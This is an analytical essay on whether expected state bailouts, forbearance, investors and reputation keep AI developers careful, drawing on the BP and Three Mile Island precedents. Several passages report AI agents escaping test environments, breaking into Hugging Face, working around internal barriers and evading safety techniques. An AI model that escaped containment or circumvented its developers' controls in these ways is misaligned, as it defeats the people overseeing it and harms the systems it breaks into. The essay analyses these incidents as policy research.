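Congress has no such power over the European Union. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue would risk a fine of $1.5 billion. It could probably afford that, so losing access to the European market might deter it more.

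Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to use these powers to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts this sort of testing outside the law, which would give the companies a defence (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

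Anthropic's prospectus, published in October for investors in its planned share sale, is consistent with this record. In it, the company warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could seriously harm its reputation however the courts decide, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks. Companies have legal reasons to mention every danger they can think of, so these warnings do not prove that Anthropic expects harsh treatment, but they are hard to reconcile with confidence that the state would protect it.

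### What each developer could expect by December 2026

OpenAI had reason to expect a share of any general support for AI investment in a market crash. It had much less reason to expect a rescue of its own shareholders, given the official denials and the opposition in both parties. It had even less reason to expect one after a disaster it had caused. Leniency from Washington was more likely than a bailout, but the limits on GPT-5.6 showed that OpenAI could not count on it. OpenAI also could not reasonably expect leniency from California or the EU.

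Anthropic had little reason to expect either kind of protection. It might benefit from general support for the industry, but the same administration had cut off its government business and then forced it to withdraw two models. Its position may have been improving by autumn. Trump had dinner with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on September 27, and told TIME the next day that he liked Amodei and that Amodei's views on safety differed from the media's portrayal of them.

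Google DeepMind's parent can absorb very large losses, so forbearance would matter more to it than a bailout. It could benefit from President Trump's general dislike of regulation, but it is also subject to European law. A bailout would be more useful to xAI, which Lichtenberg says lost $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025. Trump's talk of public stakes also covered xAI, but that gives the company little reason to expect a rescue.

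For all of them, federal protection depended heavily on political favour. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can lose that favour for reasons unrelated to safety and perhaps regain it at a dinner. Warren had already complained about the administration's close ties with AI executives and about donations to Trump's new White House ballroom. A developer that thinks protection works this way may put more effort into pleasing officials than into testing its models.

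A developer can also lose the federal government's favour before needing it. Developers benefit immediately from leniency about testing, but leniency after a disaster is much less certain, because the disaster may happen years later, under a different president and with the public angry. Expecting federal leniency is therefore more likely to weaken developers' compliance with rules that apply before release than to remove their fear of penalties afterwards.

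## Which AI harms a bailout could repair

The hope of a bailout could make a developer careless even about AI catastrophes that no payment can repair, such as those that kill people. A state can spare the firm's owners or lenders a loss without restoring what the victims lost, and the developer's financial incentives depend only on whether the firm is rescued.

Suppose a developer's AI agents shut down a regional power grid for three weeks and several hundred people die (all the figures are invented). Removing the agents costs $10 billion, the victims' claims come to $150 billion, and the developer loses $60 billion of business. If the developer has to bear all of this, it loses $220 billion. If government engineers remove the agents, the treasury compensates the victims and nobody bills the developer, it loses only the $60 billion of business. The bailout doesn't reduce the number of deaths,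 but it removes nearly three-quarters of the developer's financial reason to prevent the disaster.

### Three sizes of harm

| Size of harm | Example | Can money repair it? | Can the state rescue the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial failure or ordinary accident | An unprofitable model, or leaked customer records | Mostly | Yes, but a large developer rarely needs it after an accident |
| Disaster with mass casualties or very large damage | A long power failure, or an epidemic from an engineered virus | Only in part | Yes |
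| Civilisation-ending event | Human extinction | No | No |

The middle group is wide because the cost of rescuing a company depends on the size of the company rather than the size of the disaster. A government that could never pay for $16 trillion of damage could still spend $100 billion to keep the responsible developer running, though it might not want to, since the public would be angrier after a larger disaster.

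For harms in the last group, neither the state nor the developer would be in a position to make use of a bailout. The state also loses one of its usual reasons for charging companies in advance. As Trout points out, governments run disaster insurance programmes partly to reduce what they would otherwise have to pay after a disaster, but after an extinction there would be no claims to pay.

### What the government did after *Deepwater Horizon*

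The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows how much help a state gave after a disaster with a clear culprit. On April 20 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig that the oil company BP was leasing, killed 11 men. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* describes a response, led by the Coast Guard, that at its height involved 47,000 people and nearly 7,000 vessels, including BP's contractors.

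The government supplied command, staff and scientific oversight, but it could not stop the leak on its own. BP designed and built the containment devices. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by staff of the national commission on the disaster, reports that the agency responsible for deepwater wells had at most five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts. Two of the agency's employees recalled senior officials asking what they would do if the government took over, and both said they would hire a major oil company.

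A government trying to contain a dangerous AI model might depend on the developer in the same way, because the developer's staff would know the model best. The government would then have a reason to keep the company running at least until the emergency was over.

BP was still charged for the emergency help it depended on. Under a 1990 law, a federal fund pays for the emergency response to an oil spill and then charges the companies responsible. *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011), a report by the federal audit office GAO, found that the government had sent 11 invoices totalling $711 million by the end of May 2011, and that BP had paid them all. The Justice Department billed the responsible companies separately for another $81.6 million that the law did not cover. The Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* (2015) announced a final settlement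 worth $20.8 billion, which included $600 million for remaining claims such as unreimbursed federal expenses.

Before the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, BP might have expected to pay less than it did. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made companies pay the whole cost of a clean-up but limited their liability for other damages to $75 million, unless they had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. Eight weeks after the explosion, BP agreed with President Obama to set aside $20 billion for claims, and a court later found that it had been grossly negligent. An oil company that wrongly relied on the limit might still have taken less care to prevent a spill.

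Obama also had a reason to keep BP in business. In the White House's *Meeting Obligations to the Gulf Coast* (2010), he called it "a strong and viable company" and said it was in everyone's interest that it remain so. The settlement spread BP's payments over years, and a bankrupt BP could not have paid its victims. Governments can therefore find it harder to let a company fail when it owes the public a great deal of money.

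The same concern could lead a government to ask for less. Court rulings had allowed a pollution penalty of up to $13.7 billion against BP, which settled for $5.5 billion. Leniency may explain some of the difference, but BP was appealing the rulings, and the law required the court to consider other factors, including efforts to limit the damage.

Tax deductions reduced BP's costs further. In the summer of 2010, the company expected $32 billion of spill costs to cut its taxes by about $10 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Deductible Expenses* (2010). U.S. PIRG's *Deepwater Horizon Settlement Comes with $5.35 Billion Tax Windfall* later estimated the saving on the 2015 settlement alone at $5.35 billion. A Los Angeles Times column, *BP's $20.8-billion oil spill settlement may give it a huge tax deduction* (2015), complained that taxpayers would cover much of the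 bill.

These deductions did cost the treasury money, but they are a poor example of moral hazard because companies can usually deduct safety spending too. At a 35 percent tax rate, $100 of safety spending costs a profitable company $65, and avoiding $100 of damages saves it $65, so the deductions don't change the trade-off between the two. Fines are not deductible, so avoiding a $100 fine saves the full $100, which makes safety spending more attractive.

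The spill is therefore weak evidence for charity hazard, at least where the responsible company is rich and a law already assigns the costs. Other spills left more for the fund to cover. GAO had counted about 51 spills since 1990 that cost more than $1 million each, and the responsible companies had paid between 72 and 78 percent of the total. The fund, which relied mainly on a tax on oil, paid the rest. An AI developer with heavy losses could leave the state a larger share than BP did, and without a law like the 1990 one, the state might never bill the developer.

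### Why sharing the danger does not produce enough care

If an AI disaster threatened everyone, the people running the developer would be in danger too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but much less than the danger warrants. Suppose a developer has a thousand employees who each value their own survival at $10 million, and that $1 billion of safety work would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The reduction in their own risk is worth $100 million to the employees, a tenth of what the work costs. To eight billion people who valued their lives at the same rate, it would be worth $800 trillion.

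Competition can weaken even this motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which a disaster would ruin both. Each developer considers only its own loss, whereas a planner acting for both would count both losses. In a strict winner-takes-all race, the size of the disaster has no effect on a developer's choice between leading and following. A developer that holds back gives up the prize without avoiding the disaster if its rival would create the same danger anyway.

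Perversely, a developer in the model that considers itself safer than its rival also has more reason to hurry the more it fears a catastrophe, because it wants to finish first.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that the winner of a hasty race would face the same catastrophic risks as everyone else. Developers might therefore all prefer to slow down together, but only if each expects a better result from everyone slowing down than from everyone racing. A developer may not expect that if it thinks the danger is small or its own chance of winning is high.

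Disagreement among developers about the danger is a further problem, because the most optimistic of them is likely to act first. This is a form of the **winner's curse**, which *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) introduces with an auction. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, and they bid for the pair. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Alice has $30, assumes that Bob has the average of $50, and bids $80. If Bob reasons in the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30, or $15 on average. She then pays about $65 for wallets that hold about $45. She should have realised that winning would mean Bob had less than she assumed.

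Bidders for mineral rights and book contracts have suffered from the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value. An AI developer that is ahead of its rivals may likewise have underestimated the danger, so it should doubt its own estimate. Trout argues that companies can learn to correct such errors when accidents are frequent, but not when they are rare and catastrophic. Experienced insurers protect themselves by charging more for risks they are unsure about. Young AI companies have had little chance to learn similar habits.

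The **unilateralist's curse**, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016, means that one developer's mistake is enough for a dangerous model to be released, however cautious the others are. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a release required two developers to judge the model safe, the chance would fall to about 9 percent. This requirement would help less if the developers used the same flawed test, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

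*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the same name for its result about developers that rush because they distrust a rival. In Trout's version the problem comes from misjudging the danger, but here a developer may see the danger clearly and race because of it.

None of this is moral hazard, because ruling out bailouts would not make an overconfident developer recognise the danger or a frightened one trust its rivals.

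### Where expected protection can still reduce care

An expected bailout has little effect on how carefully developers prevent ordinary accidents. A large developer can pay for these accidents itself, and they don't create an emergency that requires a government response. Forbearance matters more here, because a developer may expect a regulator to overlook a data leak or waive the fine.

An expected bailout can do the most damage in the middle group. The developer would survive to benefit from a rescue, and the costs it might escape are large enough to influence how long it tests a model. The effect is weaker if the developer's owners expect to lose everything, or if the developer expects to pay a bill like BP's. Forbearance can also reduce care here, whether the state leaves rules unenforced before release or lightens penalties after a disaster.

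A bailout or a waived penalty would be worth nothing to a developer after a civilisation-ending event, because both would come too late. The only state protection that can directly make a developer less careful about such an event is forbearance before release, such as letting it skip a required test, because the developer benefits immediately.

But expecting a bailout can still increase the risk of extinction indirectly, because safety work rarely guards against only one size of harm. Suppose a $1 billion test would lower the chance of a disaster in the middle group by 0.3 percentage points, and that such a disaster would cost the developer $500 billion. The test would save the developer $1.5 billion in expected losses, so it would run the test. If it expected the state to cover half the loss, the test would save it only $750 million, so it would cancel the test. The same test might have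 revealed that the model could escape human control. The claim that nobody can bail out an AI catastrophe is therefore reassuring only about safety work that guards solely against the very worst outcomes.

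## Whether investors and strategic partners punish catastrophic risk

Shareholders are the last to be paid when a company fails, so they have a financial reason to stop it from taking reckless risks. If AI investors did this, a developer might have to stay careful even when it expected help or leniency from the state. If they have never done so, state protection can't have weakened their discipline, and the developer's lack of care must have other causes.

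### What investors have at stake

Investors have more reason to discipline developers as the companies become more valuable. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A shortcut that added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that destroyed the company would cost its shareholders $15 billion on average. They should object unless they expect the state to restore their shares' value.

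Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, but they keep all the gains. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a month of tests would raise the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 3 percent, or $45 billion, but add a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $5 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders would gain $30 billion on average from skipping the tests, while everyone else would lose $50 billion.

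Venture investors have even less reason to be cautious, because they expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few very large successes. A fund that puts $100 million into a developer loses the same amount whether the developer runs out of customers or causes an epidemic. If racing raised the chance of a hundredfold return from 5 to 6 percent, it would be worth another $100 million to the fund on average, however much damage the failures did.

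Chip makers and cloud companies earn more when developers build faster. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon and Google also own Anthropic shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Amazon wrote up the value of its holding by billions of dollars in the second quarter of 2026. Slower growth at Anthropic would hurt Amazon and Google as both suppliers and shareholders.

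Long contracts give suppliers a reason to want their customer to survive. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver the capacity, so they will not collect the full amount if a disaster ruins Anthropic first. They could rent the computers to another developer, unless the disaster had led governments to shut down the whole industry. A federal guarantee for data-centre loans, of the kind OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025, would reduce this reason for caution.

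### Owners of the whole market

Large pension and index funds own part of almost every listed company, so a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt them badly. Suppose a fund holds $1 trillion of shares, including $20 billion in one developer (the figures are invented). Hasty releases would make the developer 10 percent more valuable, a gain of $2 billion for the fund. They would also add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that wiped out the developer and cut the value of the fund's other shares by 30 percent. The extra risk would cost the fund about $3.1 billion on average, so it should want the developer to slow down, whereas an investor who owned only the developer would want it to hurry.

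Expected state support could make the fund favor haste. If the fund believed that the government would prop up markets after a disaster and halve the fall in its other shares, the extra risk would cost it only about $1.7 billion, less than it would gain from haste. The developer's owners would then put less pressure on it to be careful, even if the developer expected no rescue for itself.

To act on its interest in safety, such a fund would need votes, or at least enough information to know when to sell.

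### Who has the votes

A fund that wanted Anthropic to slow down could not outvote the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes a single Class F share that the seven co-founders hold jointly and that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The public can buy only Class A shares, whose holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing as quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them.

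The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

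This structure can protect safety work from impatient shareholders, but it also stops cautious shareholders from demanding more of it. How careful Anthropic is therefore depends heavily on its founders' views. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, and the Class F share gives no claim on profits, so the founders could keep control while their financial stake shrinks. They would then have less to gain from rushing and less to lose if the company failed.

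Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. That record gives investors little financial reason to insist on votes.

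Strategic partners can influence a developer without holding votes, because they supply the computing power it needs to train large models. Google or Amazon could make a new contract conditional on better testing. But a supplier that did so would risk losing the sale to a competitor, and would bear the cost of a precaution that mostly benefited other people.

### What companies tell investors

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the one Meta published when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Nolan quotes the prospectus's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended,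 and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment with a more specific warning. It said it might "imminently" reach a threshold its own safety framework sets for AI that dramatically speeds up progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about AI's risks, but they cannot tell from a general warning whether the company is more careful than OpenAI, or whether it tested its latest model for long enough. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus describes harms only as risks to Anthropic.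 He proposes a second document on the harms to everyone else.

US disclosure law encourages this narrow focus. Companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so they can leave out harm to strangers if they don't expect it to cost them anything. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies disclose in practice, using 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems contributed to harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or used such systems. Two language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filings from before and after.

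In half of those cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not before changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent.

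The figure of one half depends on how finely the researchers sort the risks. If a warning about any kind of AI harm counted, only 26 percent of the incidents would lack one. The study also covers only harms that have already happened, so it can't show how well companies warn of unprecedented disasters. It shows that investors who rely on filings hear mainly about failures likely to cost the company money. They rarely hear about particular accidents, because only about 1 percent of the incidents led a company to revise its warnings to refer to the incident.

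Better disclosure might help. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings. But investors can compare mines' injury counts every year, whereas an AI developer may have no accidents for years while the chance of a catastrophe rises.

### What investors ask about

Many investors have shown little interest in catastrophic risk, even when companies warn of it. In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's share sale, insiders at the company warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared, and said the question did not necessarily come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused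 on revenue. According to the article, talk of danger might even help sales, because companies and governments may feel they have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

Mark Malek, the chief investment officer of the brokerage Siebert, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. He pointed to CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Investor pressure to prevent such failures could still help reduce catastrophic risk, because tests that catch ordinary failures sometimes reveal more serious ones.

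Only a few people gave these views, but none of them said investors were relaxed because they expected a government rescue. One investor, Paul Kedrosky, said some instead believed that talk of doom could lead the White House to take part of the company and dilute their shares. The more likely reason for investors' lack of interest is that they can do almost nothing to protect a portfolio against the end of civilisation.

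Some analysts ask what AI models that escape control would mean for Anthropic's investors, as an interviewer did in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. But when PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, assessed Anthropic before the IPO, it used the phrase "the priced risk" for a danger concerning the company's supply of computing power.

### Whether share prices reflect AI risk

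In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined whether investors demand a higher return for holding the shares most exposed to AI risks, which is what economists mean by "pricing" a risk. A higher required return makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money, which gives them a reason to reduce their exposure.

Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025. A statistical model grouped them into 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 that were relevant enough to AI risk. She compared the wording of these topics with the seven categories in a catalogue of AI risks from MIT to produce daily measures of news about four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. She then estimated how strongly each US stock moved with unexpected changes in each kind of news, and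 whether the most exposed stocks later earned different returns.

Only the misinformation measure had a reliable effect. The stocks that rose most with it earned about half a percentage point more per month than those that rose least, after adjusting for other common influences on returns. But the measure's label is misleading, because it peaked mainly when newspapers covered AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and developers' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets this to mean that the news made policy clearer, and that investors want higher returns for holding companies that suffer when policy is uncertain.

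The catalogue's category for system safety failures is the closest to the catastrophes at issue here. None of the topics matched it well enough to produce a measure, so Shen could not test whether investors price that risk. Her measure of malicious use, a category that includes autonomous weapons, had no reliable effect. Her sample covers US listed companies in general, and Anthropic was not yet listed.

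If investors do watch policy more closely than danger, forbearance could matter a great deal to them. They might worry about a failed safety test only because a regulator could delay the product, and would stop worrying if they expected the regulator to do nothing. However, Shen's result is about the clarity of policy, and investors might be as content with clear, strict rules as with clear, lenient ones.

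Anthropic's share sale gives a cruder indication of what investors will tolerate. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because the company has a legal duty to people other than its shareholders. The shares sold for $83 each, above the expected range. They closed their first day at $97.17, up 17 percent, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that the total came to 1.127 billion shares after the banks managing the sale bought their extra allotment, which is about $93.5 billion at the sale price.

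Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident did not stop them from paying far more for a frontier developer in November. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in the meantime, and nobody knows what its shares would have sold for without the incident. Investors may also have thought that OpenAI's trouble would help a rival with a reputation for caution. Neither company's shares traded publicly in July, so there are no daily prices to show how investors first reacted.

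Strategic partners also kept doing business. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. This is weak evidence of Google's views on safety, since Google receives the money.

### Are AI developers still unlike banks?

Unlike Continental Illinois, Anthropic has raised most of its money from investors who cannot demand it back. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by the October filing and still had $131 billion on hand.

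By November 10, Anthropic had made fixed commitments to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

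Such commitments can tempt shareholders to gamble for the same reason that a bank's debt can. If a developer with little cash rushes a release and it fails, its suppliers go unpaid and bear much of the loss. Shareholders in a developer with large reserves would bear the loss themselves, so they have more reason to be careful.

For now Anthropic is closer to the second case, since its cash exceeds a year of commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts so it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. But its reserves are small compared with the $451.6 billion it expects to owe by the end of 2030. If growth stopped, the suppliers would have much more at risk than they do today.

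A run on Anthropic would also differ from a run on a bank, because its suppliers have agreed to be paid over nearly two decades, while its customers can leave quickly. An accident that drove customers away could cut its revenue within weeks, and it would still owe its suppliers. This gives a developer with large payment commitments a strong reason to avoid accidents that its customers would notice.

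Debt can also build up among a developer's partners instead of on its own books, as it has among OpenAI's data-centre partners. Lenders who might demand caution then deal with the partners instead of the developer. If a partner is as rich as Google, its lenders can rely on its other businesses and have little reason to ask about the developer's safety tests. Lenders to a small data-centre company with one main tenant have good reason to ask what could put that tenant out of business, but they would have much less reason if the government guaranteed the loan.

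## Whether reputation and fear of public backlash keep developers careful

After an accident, a developer's customers and staff can leave, and voters can demand restrictions on the whole industry. Either threat might keep a developer careful even if its shareholders care only about revenue. The state can protect a developer from restrictions much more easily than from the loss of customers and staff, because the state itself would impose the restrictions.

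### A firm's reputation and an industry's

Customers have the strongest reason to punish accidents when the accidents endanger them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked for safety lessons in other industries, gives the example of air travel. In the 1950s, major accidents happened 14 or 15 times a year, and one American in five was willing to fly. Boeing needed passengers to trust its aircraft, so it worked closely with regulators on safety. By 1991 there were four or five major accidents a year, despite at least ten times as many flights.

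A business that buys an AI model cares whether the model makes mistakes in the company's work. It has less reason to care whether the model could help someone make a weapon, since the victims would mostly be strangers. Trout notes that everyday faults are fairly visible, because public benchmarks measure how often models make things up, but that business customers struggle to evaluate wider risks. He also reports research finding that reputation improves product safety less as competition increases. One plausible reason is that competition reduces the future profits a good reputation would protect.

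An industry's shared reputation creates a different problem, because a developer that causes a disaster bears only part of the industry's losses. Suppose a disaster caused by any one of five equal developers would lead to restrictions that cost each of them $100 billion (the figures are invented). One developer could spend $1 billion on tests that would lower its chance of causing such a disaster by half a percentage point. The tests would save the industry $2.5 billion in expected losses but save that developer only $500 million, so it skips them, and the other four have the same reason to skip theirs.

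Fear of a backlash therefore works poorly unless developers can make one another take care. American nuclear power companies found a way to do this only after an accident.

### How nuclear operators came to police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Trout, the public and regulatory backlash badly hurt the industry's profits and slowed its expansion. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

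*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of one power company telling his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The companies feared that one more accident could close every reactor in the country, because there were other ways to generate electricity.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reported that, in 2010, INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each site every two years. A third were permanent staff and the rest were on loan from the industry, though the company under inspection never lent anyone just for that visit. The inspectors spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. They examined management, training and equipment, and watched how operators handled simulated emergencies.

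The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment", according to Taylor and Wolak.

Poor grades also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to the plants themselves, decontamination and interruptions to power production. NEIL charged lower premiums for plants with better grades and expected its customers to belong to INPO, so a company that left INPO risked losing its cover.

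INPO took years to gain this authority. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged it during its first five years. The decisive case began in December 1984, when inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping during their shifts. More inspections and stern letters did not fix the problems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to reopen the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

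INPO had no legal power to close Peach Bottom, so its pressure on a stubborn company depended partly on the NRC, which did. Trout adds that INPO helped bring about the dismissals by passing damaging information to the NRC. He also cites the argument that the industry keeps policing itself only because it expects stricter regulation if it stops.

Safety did improve, and Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned shutdowns became less common after 1979, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them. INPO doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the NRC also changed its oversight, fewer companies came to run more of the plants, and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes criticised INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned its independence because the industry funds it.

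This discipline came too late to prevent Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, depicts appalling safety practices before the accident. Trout points out that since 1975 a law had made operators share the cost of any major accident, yet they did not create an effective body to police themselves until one happened. AI developers may also wait for a disaster before policing themselves effectively, and an AI disaster could do far more harm.

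Companies may also forget this lesson over time. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but newer companies have been reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was planning fewer inspections, which its chairman justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator inspects less because the industry polices itself, companies will have less reason to keep policing themselves.

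The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety information. Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. To get there, rival developers would have to trust one another with sensitive information and avoid breaking competition law.

### Can a developer expect both a backlash and a bailout?

Trout calls a regulatory backlash and a bailout "mutually exclusive to an extent", so an industry that expects restrictions after a disaster has less reason to count on a rescue.

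Taylor and Wolak's comparison of nuclear power with banking partly supports the idea that fear of public backlash keeps developers careful. Nuclear companies feared closure because the country could do without them, whereas the belief that banks are essential limited the backlash against them after the 2008 crisis. That belief also makes a bailout more likely, so a developer that persuades officials it is indispensable can both improve its chance of a bailout and reduce its risk of a severe backlash.

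The US government rescued several banks in 2008, and two years later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required 235 sets of new rules. An AI developer could likewise expect emergency money first and restrictions later.

A government can also punish one company while protecting the rest. This may encourage care, because the developer that causes the disaster bears more of the cost. In the earlier example, the disaster led to $500 billion of restrictions spread evenly over five developers. If the whole cost fell on the company responsible, the $1 billion tests would save it $2.5 billion, so it would run them even if the government helped its rivals.

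A government that restricts at first and relents later is more worrying. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident led to more rules and stronger enforcement, which a Republican Congress then attacked in the 1990s. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Exxon agreed to a $150 million criminal fine, but the authorities forgave $125 million of it in recognition of the company's clean-up work. More recently, the US government let Anthropic's two withdrawn models return in less than three weeks.

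After a disaster, a developer can expect a public backlash, followed by leniency from officials. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year from its models and discounts future profits at 10 percent annually. A permanent ban would cost it $400 billion, but a one-year suspension would cost only about $40 billion. If it expects officials to lift the ban after a year, it has about a tenth as much financial reason to avoid one.

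Trout's argument is therefore strongest when the government must choose between closing an industry and rescuing it, and weaker when the government can treat companies differently from one another or reverse its decision.

### What the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how customers reacted to a widely reported safety failure. OpenAI had reduced its models' safety restrictions for a cybersecurity test, and the models escaped through a network connection in the test environment. In *So This Is How AIs Attack*, Montenegro and Ashley (2026) blame OpenAI for the failure, noting that one of the models had already worked around the company's internal barriers in other tests.

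Few customers seem to have left OpenAI after it disclosed the incident. Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, tracks the share of its US business customers that pay each developer. Shortly before the disclosure, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* put that share at 39.5 percent for OpenAI and 42.4 percent for Anthropic. In late August, Chang's (2026) *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* reported that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic.

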